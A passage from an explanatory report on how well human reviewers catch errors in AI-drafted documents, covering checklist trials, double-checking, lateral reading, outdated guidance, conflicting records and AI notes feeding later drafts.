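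An office could keep the measurement current by occasionally planting errors in live drafts and checking whether reviewers find them. The planted errors would have to be rare, or they would change the catch rate being measured. If one in 100 drafts had a planted error, a reviewer who handles 20 drafts a day would see about one a week. Collecting 40 results per reviewer would take most of a year, though a team could reach 40 much sooner by pooling its results. The software would also have to stop drafts with planted errors from going out, because Biro's figures suggest reviewers would miss about two in three of the errors.

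## Does a checklist make reviewers catch more?

No one appears to have published a trial that compares how many errors reviewers of AI drafts catch when some are given a source-validation checklist and others are not. The evidence has to come from other tasks, some of which, such as surgery, are not very similar to reviewing drafts.

There is little research on any kind of human review of AI-written drafts. *From authoring to editing*, a paper on trainee doctors and ambient scribes, points out that published evaluations measure time and workload, not whether clinicians catch errors in the notes. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026) reports a similar shortage of research on how ordinary users check AI text.

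Some hospitals give reviewers a structured form. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, doctors assessed 356 AI notes with a form covering accidental inclusions, accidental omissions, hallucinations and bias. The protocol for *Artificial Intelligence–Mediated Discharge Document for Accessible Health Care (AIM-HEALTH)* has doctors sort errors into seven categories. Both projects use their forms to count errors, but neither compares doctors with and without a form, so they can't show whether one helps doctors catch more errors.

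### A list of questions for checking AI answers

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues ran the closest experiment, reported in *Confirmation bias* (2025). They paid 106 freelancers in the UK to judge GPT-4's answers to 48 hard questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers. GPT-4 argued for one and was right 75% of the time. Participants knew it was usually but not always right, and spent about 20 minutes researching each question online.

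Half of the reviewers also got a list of points to research, ranked by priority. For a Lojban translation of "I could do nothing but cry", the list included looking up the exact meaning of the key word in each option, which is much more specific than "check the answer".

The list didn't help. People who had it were right 73% of the time, against 74% for those who didn't. Both groups would have done about as well by accepting every answer. The groups also didn't differ significantly on the questions GPT-4 got wrong, where catching more errors would have raised accuracy.

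In the first wave of 67 people, those with the checklist did slightly worse, and the difference was statistically significant. That disadvantage disappeared in the second wave, when participants earned a $15 bonus for each correct answer and could stop researching once they were sure. The second wave had only 39 people, though, so the bonus may not explain the change.

The list itself was probably part of the problem. GPT-4 wrote it, and experts thought only about 40% of its questions would help a non-expert. The participants also lacked expertise in the subjects, unlike most clinicians and advisers. A short list written by someone who knows the typical errors might do better. But the result is a reason not to assume that a sensible-looking list of questions will improve on a person's own judgement.

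### Telling reviewers what to look for

Programmers review each other's code before release. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) tested whether a checklist helps them find security flaws. The researchers planted two flaws in 160 lines of code. One wrote users' passwords into an error log, and the other protected passwords with MD5, an old method that attackers can now break. The researchers randomly assigned each of 150 developers one of four sets of instructions.

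| Instructions | Developers | Found the logged password | Found MD5 | Share of all planted flaws found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review the code | 33 | 3% | 21% | 12% |
| Review it for security | 41 | 46% | 61% | 54% |
| Same, with a 22-item checklist | 35 | 46% | 57% | 51% |
| Same, with a 7-item checklist tailored to the code | 41 | 46% | 68% | 57% |

(The last column pools the two flaws. The paper prints 61% for MD5 in the bottom row, but its own count of 28 out of 41 developers is 68%.)

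Developers caught far more of the planted security flaws when they were told to look for security problems. Adding a checklist made almost no further difference, although both checklists had items covering the flaws and the software warned developers about unanswered items. Developers who had a question about a flaw on the screen still missed it about half the time.

The developers' explanations help to show why. Many who missed a flaw without the security instruction had been thinking about structure and readability. Those who had the instruction and still missed MD5 most often cited a lack of knowledge. A question about weak algorithms is of limited use to someone who doesn't know that MD5 is one, just as "Is this rule current?" is of limited use to a reviewer who doesn't know that the rule has changed.

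With about 40 developers in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a rise of ten percentage points. Still, it shows that a trial of a source-validation checklist would need a third group of reviewers, whose managers tell them to look for outdated rules, conflicting records and omissions but give them no list. Without that group, researchers could credit the checklist with an improvement that came from a one-sentence instruction.

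Such a trial wouldn't have to be huge. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the catch rate from a third to a half, each group would need about 133 opportunities to catch a planted error. Thirty-four reviewers per group, with four errors each, would provide that. The trial would need somewhat more reviewers if some people are consistently better than others at catching errors.

Speich, Mann and colleagues (2023) tested a checklist for omissions on a larger scale in *Reminding Peer Reviewers of Reporting Guideline Items to Improve Completeness*, which reports two randomised trials with medical journals. For half of the manuscripts, the journal emailed peer reviewers a list of ten important items that authors often leave out, and asked them to request any that were missing. The email did not make a statistically significant difference in either trial. Published articles adequately reported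 69.3% of the items with the email and 66.6% without it in the first trial, and 46.1% and 45.6% in the second.

These trials measured the published article, not what the reviewers noticed, so they can't distinguish a reviewer who ignored the email from one who spotted a gap that the author then didn't fill. That distinction hardly matters to a patient or a claimant, because the final document is incomplete either way.

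### Surgery: a famous success and a disappointing sequel

The best-known evidence in favour of checklists comes from operating theatres. In *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009) introduced the World Health Organization's 19-item checklist at eight hospitals, from Seattle to Ifakara in Tanzania. Staff go through it aloud before anaesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room. They confirm, for instance, that they have the right patient, that antibiotics were given within the past hour and that no sponge is missing.

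The study included 3,733 patients before the change and 3,955 after it. Deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share of patients with a complication fell from 11.0% to 7.0%. The share who received all six safety steps tracked in the study rose from 34.2% to 56.7%, so more than four in ten still missed at least one.

Those results are impressive, but the study had no control group. Along with the checklist, each hospital got a local leader, support from management, feedback on its weak points and a full-time data collector. The programme also required formal team briefings, which none of the eight hospitals had held before.

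A much larger test came from Ontario, where hospitals adopted surgical checklists between 2008 and 2010 and the province made them report publicly how often they used them. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared three months before adoption with three months after it at 101 hospitals, covering more than 200,000 procedures. After adjustment for differences between patients, deaths went from 0.71% to 0.65% and complications from 3.86% to 3.82%. Neither change was statistically significant. Six hospitals had significantly fewer complications afterwards, and three had significantly more.

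Several explanations are possible:

- **Ontario had less to prevent.** Its death rate before the checklist was about half that of the eight hospitals, and 61% of its patients went home the same day. But deaths didn't fall significantly among emergency patients either, although 4.5% of them had been dying.
- **Staff may have ticked the boxes without doing the checks.** Almost all of the large community hospitals reported 99% or 100% compliance. The surgeon and safety researcher Lucian Leape found this hard to believe, according to The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*. The compliance figures also date from 2013, years after the operations in the study.
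- **The checklist may need the support that came with it.** Urbach and colleagues note that only studies with team training or a broader safety programme had matched the original results. Lack of training can't be the whole answer, though, since 97 of the 101 hospitals ran some special programme or course.
- **The study may have missed a real benefit.** Its confidence interval for deaths runs from a 20% reduction in the odds to a 3% increase.

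In a response published by Longwoods, people who had helped introduce the checklist across Canada objected to the study's methods and worried that the study would harm patients. The debate has continued in later research. *Evaluating Surgical Safety and Quality Assurance*, a hospital audit, cites studies linking better outcomes to consistent use of the checklist. That fits the box-ticking explanation, but well-run hospitals may simply be better at both using checklists and keeping patients alive.

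The Incidental Economist's *Why didn't checklists make surgery safer in Ontario?* contrasts Ontario's surgical checklists with Peter Pronovost's work on catheter infections. That work used a narrower checklist, and the average infection rate fell from 7.7 to 1.4 per 1,000 catheter-days.

An office that adopts a source-validation checklist can easily report that reviewers completed it for 99% of drafts. The Ontario hospitals could also report 99% completion of their checklist. Completion rates don't measure how many errors reviewers catch, so they would be worth collecting only alongside results from planted errors or independent rechecks.

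### What a second checker adds

Another option is to have two people check. Hospitals often require two nurses to verify the patient, drug and dose before anyone gives a high-risk medicine.

In theory, adding a second reviewer catches many more errors. If each reviewer catches half of the errors and they miss errors independently, both miss 0.5 × 0.5 = 25%, so together they catch 75%. Reviewers in Biro's study of patient messages caught about a third of the errors. At that rate, two independent reviewers would catch about 56%.

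But people tend to miss the same things. Suppose half of the errors are easy and half are hard, and each checker catches 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones. Each person still catches 50% of all errors. Together they catch 99% of the easy errors and 19% of the hard ones, or 59% overall. The second person adds nine percentage points, rather than the 25 they would add if the two checkers' misses were unrelated. In the benefits case with the outdated £320 limit, two reviewers who trust the advisers' guide would both approve the answer.

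The other problem is priming. If the first nurse says "That's 5 mg, isn't it?", the second confirms that answer instead of working it out. Suppose the first checker catches 50% of errors and a primed second checker catches only a fifth of the rest. Together they catch 60%. Each checker may also take less care because they know there is another. If that lowers each one's catch rate from 50% to below about 29%, the pair catches fewer errors than one careful person, even if their misses are independent.

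Evidence from hospitals suggests a modest gain at best. *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* describes a study that found 2.12 errors per 1,000 doses after double-checking and 2.98 after single-checking. That is a 29% reduction, or less than one error per 1,000 doses, and the study's researchers doubted that it mattered clinically.

A systematic review by Koyama and colleagues found too little evidence to conclude that double-checking lowers error rates, according to *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units*. Most of the studies reviewed didn't establish whether the two checks were independent, so it was unclear whether a proper double-check had taken place. *Assessing the Effectiveness of Interventions Implemented by Nurses* cites the same review as showing that double-checking is not effective, which overstates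 the finding.

Checks recorded as done were probably often not done as intended. According to *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a documented check may have been anything from an independent one to a confirmation by someone who already knew the expected answer. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation with planted errors, staff performed a median of one of the seven steps in a double-check. Only 63% noticed that a drug had expired, although the date was presumably visible.

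An AI draft gives reviewers an answer before they have looked for one, so they are already primed, like a second checker who has seen the first checker's result. Looking up the important facts before reading the draft would address this. The benefits reviewer could first find the current limit on the department's rates page, and a second reviewer could do the same without seeing the first one's notes. This would take longer than adding a second signature, so it makes most sense for the few facts that decide the case.

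### General reminders and specific lists in diagnosis

Doctors have tried two kinds of checklist for avoiding wrong diagnoses. One kind reminds them to think again. *A portable mnemonic to facilitate checking for cognitive errors* describes an example with ten questions, including whether there are diagnoses the doctor must not miss. The other kind lists specific content, such as the possible causes of a patient's main symptom.

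A checklist that names specific diagnoses should help more than a general reminder to think again. *Differential diagnosis checklists reduce diagnostic error differentially* explains that doctors often miss a diagnosis because they never considered it or settled on another one too early. A list shows them the possibility they missed, while a reminder relies on them to think of it. The paper reports a randomised experiment, and its title indicates that such lists reduced errors, but not uniformly.

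Other results are mixed. In *Diagnostic Errors*, trainees with lists of possible diagnoses made slightly fewer errors than trainees without them, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. The systematic review *Strategies to reduce diagnostic errors* covers four checklist studies. Three were favourable, and the fourth, which used a checklist of symptoms, showed no improvement over usual care. In one of the favourable studies, heart experts used the checklist to verify a diagnosis, which is closer to reviewing a draft than diagnosing from scratch is.

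A specific list helps only with what is on it. A list of required contents for a discharge summary wouldn't help a reviewer notice the absence of an unusual detail that nobody had thought to list. The question "What is missing?" covers everything in principle, but it doesn't give a tired reviewer a place to start.

The wording of a general prompt may matter too. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested prompts meant to make people question an AI system's plan and draft during a writing task. People given prompts about assumptions missed errors significantly less often than people given "what if" prompts, though the effect was small.

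### Why checking the page itself can mislead

Librarians and teachers have long used checklists to help students judge websites. The best known is the CRAAP test, which asks about a page's currency, relevance, authority, accuracy and purpose. Students usually answer these questions by examining the page.

*Lateral Reading* (Wineburg and McGrew, 2017) compared how Stanford undergraduates, university professors and professional fact-checkers judge online sources. The students and professors mostly stayed on the site and read it closely. According to a Phi Delta Kappan article on the study, both groups often fell for official-looking logos and domain names. The fact-checkers soon left the site and opened new tabs to find what others said about the organisation behind it. They learned more from less reading, often in a fraction of the time. C&RL News' *Rethinking CRAAP* adds that the professors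 did barely better than the undergraduates, so general education and careful reading weren't enough.

The objection to page-based checklists is that the publisher controls nearly everything they cover. Anyone can add a logo, a list of references and a professional-looking "About" page. McGrew and colleagues, quoted in Grand Valley State University's *Effectively and Efficiently Reading the Credibility of Online Sources*, argue that checklists keep students' attention on the site, when the quickest way to learn about it is to look it up elsewhere on the web.

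People can learn lateral reading, the method fact-checkers use. In a classroom trial described by Edutopia, students who had six 50-minute lessons in it improved their scores by 71%, compared with 25% for students who had their normal government classes.

Unlike a student on an unfamiliar website, a benefits adviser usually knows who wrote the guide and has good reason to trust them, but the guide may be out of date. The same method works in both cases because the reader checks another source.

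Consulting other sources isn't sufficient, though. In Recchia's experiment, participants did their own online research and became more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones. The researchers suspect that finding support for any part of an answer made people trust its conclusion. In the benefits case, a reviewer might search for the grant, find several sites that confirm its name, purpose and even the £320 limit, and feel reassured. A better search starts with the fact that could overturn the answer, here the limit in force on the day of the claim.

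Making sources easy to open also seems to help. In an experiment with 308 people, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that clickable sources made people less likely to accept wrong AI answers and more likely to accept right ones. Explanations made people more likely to accept right and wrong answers alike.

### When a checklist is likely to help

Across these fields, checklists have looked most useful when the items are specific, each one requires an action that someone else could observe, staff have time to do it, and somebody acts when an item fails. This judgement rests on scattered evidence, not on a trial that varied each condition. Braz's tailored list was specific and still added little, so specific items alone don't guarantee that a checklist will help.

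The questions in a source-validation checklist meet these conditions to very different degrees.

| Question | Is it specific? | Action that someone else can check | What should follow a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the source exist? | Yes | Open it and save the link | Remove the claim or find a real source |
| Does it support the claim? | Yes | Mark the exact passage | Correct the claim |
| Is it the version in force? | Only if it names the rule or figure to look up | Write down the current rule, its start date and where it appears | Correct the draft and replace the old document |
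| Does it apply here? | Partly | Note which area or group the source covers | Find the right source |
| Do other records agree? | Only if it names the records to open | Note the date and content of a separately written record | Send the conflict to someone who can resolve it |
| What is missing? | No, unless it comes with a list of required contents | Mark where each required item appears | Add the item, or explain why it doesn't belong |

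The first two questions work best, but a reviewer who opened the source would find those errors anyway. The questions about current rules and other records need rewriting for each kind of draft. A tax office could list the thresholds that change every April, and a hospital ward could list the clinic letters and pharmacy record. Someone would have to keep those lists up to date, or reviewers would be checking drafts against outdated information.

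Time for the checks is harder to provide. Harvard School of Public Health's *hospital sites demonstrate surgical safety checklist drops deaths and complications* quotes the surgical team's advice that checklists must be "short, extremely simple, and carefully tested in the real world". The full source-validation list isn't short, and applying it to one sentence takes, at a rough guess, ten and a half minutes. An office would do better to choose two or three questions for each type of draft, based on the errors it finds in its own rechecks.

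A longer checklist may also produce more false alarms. Nobody seems to have measured this with human reviewers of AI drafts, but *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) tested it with language models as the checkers. On one set of AI answers, a model with no checklist caught 88.1% of the answers with unsupported content and wrongly failed 19.4% of the faithful ones. With ten checks, it caught 95.0% but wrongly failed 58.8%.

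At those rates, if 100 of 1,000 drafts were wrong, the ten checks would catch about seven more bad drafts and wrongly flag about 355 more good ones. Human reviewers may apply a list less literally, but if they did anything similar, they would waste a lot of time and might start ignoring the items that fail most often.

The last condition, that somebody acts on a failed item, depends mostly on the organisation. Speich's peer reviewers could ask for missing information but couldn't add it themselves. A reviewer of an AI draft may likewise be unable to choose between two doses or delete an outdated guide. The form should name the person who can make those decisions, and the software should block sign-off until that person has answered.

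## Outdated guidance and conflicting records

Naming the person who can delete an outdated guide helps only if someone notices the guide is outdated. Checking the draft's citations won't reveal an outdated guide or a conflicting record, because the evidence against the draft is in a document it doesn't cite, such as a newer edition of the rule or a second record about the same patient. That is why the £320 limit and the 5 mg dose in the two invented cases passed the check.

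Links to sources help reviewers catch fabrications and misreadings more quickly. They may do some harm when guidance is outdated or records conflict, because a working link to an official page is reassuring.

### How old guidance gets into a draft

The European Association of Urology's 2024 guideline recommended considering the drug sacituzumab govitecan. The 2025 edition stopped recommending the drug after it lost its US approval for urothelial cancer, according to *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (2026). An AI draft that still suggested the drug could cite the 2024 guideline, a genuine source from a respected body.

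Outdated advice in a draft sometimes comes from the model's training. In *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026) built 721 multiple-choice questions from differences between successive versions of clinical guidelines. Each question had one option that matched the current guideline, one that matched an outdated version and two that matched neither. GPT-5, a 2025 model, chose the current answer 70.7% of the time and the outdated one 15.1% of the time.

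The models did gradually worse on newer guidelines, with no sharp drop at the date when a model's training data ended. Guan and colleagues suggest that recent guidance appears less often in training text than guidance people have cited for years. So a reviewer can't assume that a model will get a rule right just because the rule came out before the training data ended.

One search tool raised GPT-5's accuracy by 5.6 percentage points, and another lowered it by about three. In one failure, the search returned the right guideline along with other web pages, and the model gave the wrong answer.

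Old advice can also come from the office's own document store when someone adds a new edition without removing the old one. *HoH* (2025), a test of how outdated text affects AI answers, found that searches that did not account for time returned outdated text slightly more often than current text.

The GPT-5.5 test described earlier was part of a larger study by Ahmed and colleagues, who collected 317 cases in medicine, law, software and platform policy where the right answer had changed. One outdated document overturned 30% of a Llama model's correct answers and 37% of a Qwen model's, even without an instruction to trust the document. With an instruction to follow it, the figures rose to 66% and 75%.

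Telling a model to answer only from the supplied documents is a standard protection against fabrication. It works well when the documents are current, but it probably makes an outdated one more harmful.

Supplying the new guidance doesn't guarantee a fully updated answer either. *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (Zeng, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 1,709 guideline changes, giving them the old recommendation and evidence from the updated guideline each time. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, recognised the change in 98.0% of cases but applied it in full in only 77.9%. Typical failures included leaving out a condition on who should get a treatment and stating a recommendation too strongly.

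Many of these gaps were harmless, since 91.6% of that model's answers were still clinically correct. GPT-5 did most of the scoring, but two clinicians checked 300 answers, mostly from a much smaller model, and were stricter. They judged 52.0% of the answers to be fully updated, compared with GPT-5's 57.3%. A reviewer can catch this kind of error by reading the cited guideline closely, but will miss it by only confirming that the draft cites the latest edition.

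### Why the newest rule can be the wrong one

Always using the latest version would fix many of these errors but create some new ones. *Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) used 312 questions about German statutes to test models for two opposite mistakes. A model might apply a rule that parliament has since changed, or apply the new rule to events that the old one still governs.

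*When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (2026) explains that the law in force when the events happened generally applies, with exceptions, such as when the newer law better protects someone's rights. A caseworker calculating a benefit overpayment from 2024 therefore usually needs the 2024 rates, and a draft with this year's rates would be wrong even though every figure in it is current. Prior and colleagues tested retrieval systems that first identify the date of the events and then retrieve only the versions of the law in force on that date. A reviewer can likewise write down the relevant date before looking up the rule.

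Some replaced rules carry no notice, because a later law can displace an earlier one just by setting new thresholds or tax brackets, without explicitly repealing it. *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (2026) tests models on this situation, among others.

Good scores on legal tests are weak evidence that a model avoids outdated law. *NitiBench+* (2026), a benchmark for Thai law, reports that none of 53 legal benchmarks from 19 jurisdictions grades whether an answer uses the right version of the law, so a model could quote last year's version of a section and still get full marks.

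### Version mismatches in cardiology answers

In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026) counted outdated claims separately from invented ones. They wrote 160 questions on four European Society of Cardiology guidelines published between 2021 and 2025. GPT-5.4 answered without seeing the guidelines. A cheaper model, GPT-4.1-mini, split each answer into individual claims and compared each general claim with passages from the guidelines.

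The researchers ran this check three times with each of four search set-ups. In the first pass, the checking model flagged 606 claims as contradicting the guidelines. Many were repeats, and grouping them left 160 distinct claims (coincidentally the same as the number of questions). The researchers then audited every flag by hand.

| What the audit found | Flags | Distinct claims |
|---|---|---|
| True hallucination: the claim contradicts the guideline | 284 | 59 |
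| Verifier error: the claim agrees with the guideline, and the software was wrong to flag it | 235 | 75 |
| Cross-source deviation: another source supports the claim, and the guideline doesn't directly contradict it | 50 | 18 |
| Version mismatch: the claim follows a different version of the guideline | 37 | 8 |

In a version mismatch, unlike an invention, a real guideline supports the claim. For example, if the 2024 edition of a guideline changed a threshold from the 2020 edition, a draft with the old value would pass a check against the 2020 edition but fail one against the 2024 edition. The software could find such errors only because the researchers had built their reference set by hand from the four guidelines they wanted to test. If an office's reference set were a version behind, the same software would pass outdated claims and flag current ones.

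Version mismatches made up 6% of the flags, but this isn't a reliable estimate of the share of AI errors caused by stale guidance, because the 37 flags came from only eight distinct claims and the audit didn't cover claims that the software had accepted. Some of the 59 true hallucinations may also have been stale guidance. Of these, 25 were wrong numbers, and Masimov and colleagues think the model typically fails by repeating a remembered value from an older guideline, a neighbouring threshold or a similar group of patients.

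The system also rewrote the claims it had flagged, which fixed six of the eight version mismatches. That is encouraging for a checker who has the right edition. But the study didn't test human reviewers, so it didn't measure how many outdated claims a cardiologist would notice.

### Fixing the source

It is more efficient to remove an outdated page once than to rely on every reviewer to spot it. The UK's Department for Business and Trade began doing this after finding the old company fees in Google's AI overview. Di Tunno and Starr describe an audit that looked for GOV.UK pages meeting all four of these conditions:

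- nobody had updated the page in five years
- it had fewer than 11 views in those five years
- it was a type of page meant to give current information, such as guidance
- it had no owner, usually because a predecessor department had published it.

The audit found 150 pages. A page that almost nobody read used to do little damage, but AI search tools now look through obscure pages to answer narrow questions.

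Withdrawn pages normally stay on GOV.UK under a notice. The department decided to redirect them instead, because it had seen people skip the notice in user research and wanted to keep AI tools away from the pages. One commenter on the post pointed out that where a redirect leads to an archived copy, the old text could still surface if AI tools read the archive.

These conditions make sense for a first clear-out because hardly anyone will miss the pages, but they would leave a lot of stale guidance in place. The company fee changed in February 2026, so a page stating the fee that was last updated in 2024 would already be wrong but wouldn't meet the five-year condition until 2029. A popular page with an owner and one wrong figure would never meet all four conditions. GOV.UK had 700,000 pages in February 2024 and has grown since, so the audit dealt with fewer than one page in 4,000.

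The department is testing reviews at least every six months for pages that stay up. A box on each page tells readers that staff have checked it and when the next check is due. Everyone in the user research so far said the box made them more likely to use and trust the page. That trust is useful if the page is right, but a fee can change the week after a review, and readers would then trust the old figure for up to six months. Pages that list fees or rates therefore need a review on the day a figure changes, in addition to the scheduled reviews.

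Someone has to be responsible for that review. *Content isn't static* (Wilson, 2026) covers what happens when nobody clearly owns a page. The same applies to an office's internal document store, where the person who saved the advisers' guide may have left years ago.

Labels can also help if they state when a recommendation stopped applying. In another part of their study, Ahmed and colleagues took 50 old recommendations and showed models each one with a question dated before the change and a question dated after it. The dates alone made little difference. When the prompt also gave the recommendation's end date, the large Qwen model switched to the right answer in all 50 cases. The large Llama model did so in 47 cases when the end date was in a sentence and in all 50 when it was in a table. Smaller models improved less.

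"Applies to claims from 7 April 2025 to 5 April 2026" is a much better label than "Published April 2025". It should also help human reviewers, though this experiment didn't test them. For rates that change every April, the author can often include the end date from the start. For most other guidance, nobody knows the end date until a replacement appears, so someone has to add it to the old file then.

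Search software can also keep track of versions. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* cites a system called VersionRAG, which was 90% accurate on a test of questions about changing documents, compared with 58% for ordinary retrieval.

### How GOV.UK Chat handles old pages

The UK government's chatbot has many of these protections. It launched in the GOV.UK app on 14 May 2026, according to Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026). According to DSIT's *GOV.UK Chat*, the official record of the tool, the publishing system sends new text to the chatbot's search index whenever a department publishes or updates a page, which avoids the problem of an office relying on a saved copy. The index holds roughly 100,000 of the site's 700,000 or more pages, mainly because the developers leave out documents likely to contain personal data. Government Digital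 Service staff also reviewed every type of document on the site and gave more weight in the search results to the types more likely to be current and relevant.

None of this helps with a page that nobody has touched. An update reaches the index quickly, but a neglected page never triggers one.

GOV.UK Chat's measured accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest test to 90%, according to the Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026). Subject experts and automated tools scored the answers, and many of the inaccurate ones addressed only part of the question. LITRG found signs of lower accuracy on tax, but it used a much smaller set of questions.

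The 90% figure doesn't show how often the chatbot gives outdated answers. The developers verify facts against GOV.UK, so an answer that repeats an old fee from a page that was never updated could count as accurate unless an expert happened to know the new fee. According to the "Human review" section of the official record, users can see which pages informed an answer and should check them, but this won't catch an error that comes from an outdated page.

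### How records come to disagree

Records can conflict even if each was correct when it was written. The GP's list may have been right in May and the clinic's letter right in June. Each organisation keeps its own medication list and updates it when it hears of a change, so the lists disagree while a letter is in the post or in an inbox. Benefits offices have similar problems when a claimant reports a new address or a pay rise to one department and another keeps the old details.

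Copying makes the conflicts harder to see, as with the admission list in the discharge case. Clinicians often start today's note from yesterday's, so a drug the patient has since stopped taking can reappear under today's date.

A retrieval system can make similar mistakes. *ClinicalBench* (Stinard, 2026), a test of AI answers drawn from real hospital records, describes a search that returned gallstones as a current condition, although records from two admissions indicated that the problem had resolved. Stinard, an emergency doctor, also audited 120 of the test's questions and found that 56% of their automatically generated reference answers were defective. Stinard built both the test and the system it evaluates, but had little reason to exaggerate the faults in the answer key. If reference answers are this unreliable, it is hard to measure how well a model reads a messy record.

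When two records disagree, a summary can easily give one version without mentioning the other. The search may have returned only one record, or the model may have received both and used only one. A medication list has one line per drug and one dose per line, so it has no room for "5 mg according to the GP, 2.5 mg according to the heart clinic".

*CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) suggests that AI systems too readily give firm answers to questions that the records can't settle. It tested 16 systems on 750 questions about real hospital records with identifying details removed, such as whether staff had followed a protocol. A system could answer yes or no, report that the record lacked the necessary data, or report that the case was medically ambiguous. The systems got 65.3% to 76.1% right. All 16 gave firm answers to unresolvable cases more often than they declined to answer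 resolvable ones. The test mixed contradictory records with incomplete ones, so it doesn't give a separate score for conflicts. Most of the reference answers came from a panel of AI models, and clinicians checked a sample of them.

### What medication reconciliation shows

Hospitals handle conflicting medication lists through a procedure called medication reconciliation. When a patient is admitted, moves to another ward or goes home, a pharmacist, nurse or doctor gathers lists from several sources, asks the patient what they actually take, and compares all of this with the current prescriptions. A prescriber then decides how to resolve any differences.

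The study of older patients described at the start shows why accounts need to be compared. The researchers compared what patients, GPs and pharmacists reported and found conflicts for most of the patients. Ordinary care had left those conflicts unresolved, even though each patient had a doctor and a pharmacist.

This suggests that people can find conflicts when their task is to compare lists, but often miss them otherwise. A reviewer of an AI discharge summary has a harder time spotting conflicts than someone doing reconciliation, because the reviewer starts with one finished list instead of several that visibly disagree. A better draft would show the conflicting entries with their dates and sources and let the reviewer choose between them.

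Conflicts between records are easier to find than to resolve. Resolving one may depend on the patient, another clinic or a prescriber, so a reviewer could catch every conflict and still be unable to correct any before the draft is due.

### When one AI draft becomes a source for the next

After sign-off, an AI-written note becomes part of the record, and the next AI tool may use it as a source. Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026), in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, tested what happens when such a note contains a diagnosis that the record doesn't support. In their example, a doctor mentions a cancer's return only because the patient keeps asking about it, and writes that it is unlikely. An AI model might record it as a possibility that the doctors are actively considering.

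The experiment used 300 admissions from a database of real hospital records:

1. A language model reworded a passage in one of the notes without changing its meaning.
2. The same model then added a possible diagnosis that was absent from the record, in suitably cautious wording.
3. A second model read the record with each version of the passage and wrote the part of the discharge summary that describes the hospital stay.
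4. A third step compared the two summaries and counted the diagnoses that appeared only when the note contained the addition.

The main model carried over 24.6% of the added diagnoses that commonly occur with the patient's main condition, and 16.1% of those that rarely do. Across five other models, the rates ranged from 5.8% to 31.2% for common combinations and 2.5% to 23.9% for rare ones. The summaries almost always kept the cautious wording, and at most 0.6% presented the diagnosis as confirmed. Standard quality scores barely changed, so a hospital that monitored only those scores wouldn't have noticed the added diagnoses.

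An unsupported diagnosis can still cause harm when it is worded cautiously. A clinician on the research team reviewed 24 pairs of summaries and judged 14 of the added diagnoses truly unsupported. Seven of those reached the summary, and the clinician thought five of them were likely to lead to unnecessary tests or a change in treatment.

The data were partly synthetic, which limits how far the rates apply elsewhere. The hospital records date from before language models wrote notes, and the researchers inserted the errors deliberately. The experiment therefore measures how often an unsupported diagnosis in a note carries over to the summary, not how often scribes add one. The rates also depended on which model wrote the additions. When a different model wrote them, they were much shorter, and the main model carried over only 10.2% and 8.3%. The experiment covered a single step from note to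 summary, and no clinician checked either document. A good reviewer might have stopped some of these errors, and repeated copying might have spread others.

Even at the lower rates, this kind of carry-over is a problem for source checking. The claim passes because the later summary cites a signed clinical note that does contain the diagnosis. Further copies would add matching records but no new evidence, as with the ward's drug chart in the discharge case. A sensible rule would be to trace a new diagnosis back to an examination, a test result or a named clinician's decision, rather than accept another summary as evidence.

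### No catch rate for either error

No published study appears to measure how often human reviewers catch outdated guidance or conflicting records in AI drafts. The closest evidence comes from Biro's study of patient messages, where at most seven of the 20 doctors corrected the reply with outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. One reply on a well-known topic isn't enough to estimate a general rate, and the study included no conflicting records.

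The closest larger test used an AI model as the reviewer. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) found that Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 23 of 24 citations of replaced technical standards when it had only the texts, but only one of 24 when it also had an incomplete register that listed the old standards as still in force. People may or may not rely on such a register less than the model did.

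Reviewers probably catch outdated guidance and conflicting records less often than misquoted figures, because they have to look for a document that the draft doesn't mention. A planted-error study could test this fairly cheaply. Researchers would put outdated rules, and doses that conflict with another record, into some drafts. They would make the current rule and the other record available in the usual systems, and log which documents each reviewer opened. They should count finding a conflict separately from resolving it correctly. They would also need some drafts that rightly apply an old rule to an old event, so that a reviewer who changes every old date doesn't get a perfect score.

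## What happens to checking under real workloads

Looking up a current rule or a second record takes time, and many offices buy AI drafting tools because their staff are short of time. Children's social workers in Dumfries and Galloway, a rural council area in Scotland, worked an average of nine unpaid hours a week before the council adopted a transcription tool. Stephen Morgan, who runs the council's social work services, described the change in CELCIS's webinar *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?*. Staff in the pilot team saved up to nine hours a week on average and felt they were getting on top of their records for the first time in a long while.

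Morgan's rule is that "every single note must be edited" before a social worker copies it into the case system. The council required 1,100 staff to take training but made the tool optional, and about 300 now use it regularly. Line managers also check that records are personal to the family and don't look as though AI wrote them, but a manager who wasn't at the meeting can't tell from the record alone that a sentence is invented.

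### Two minutes or an hour

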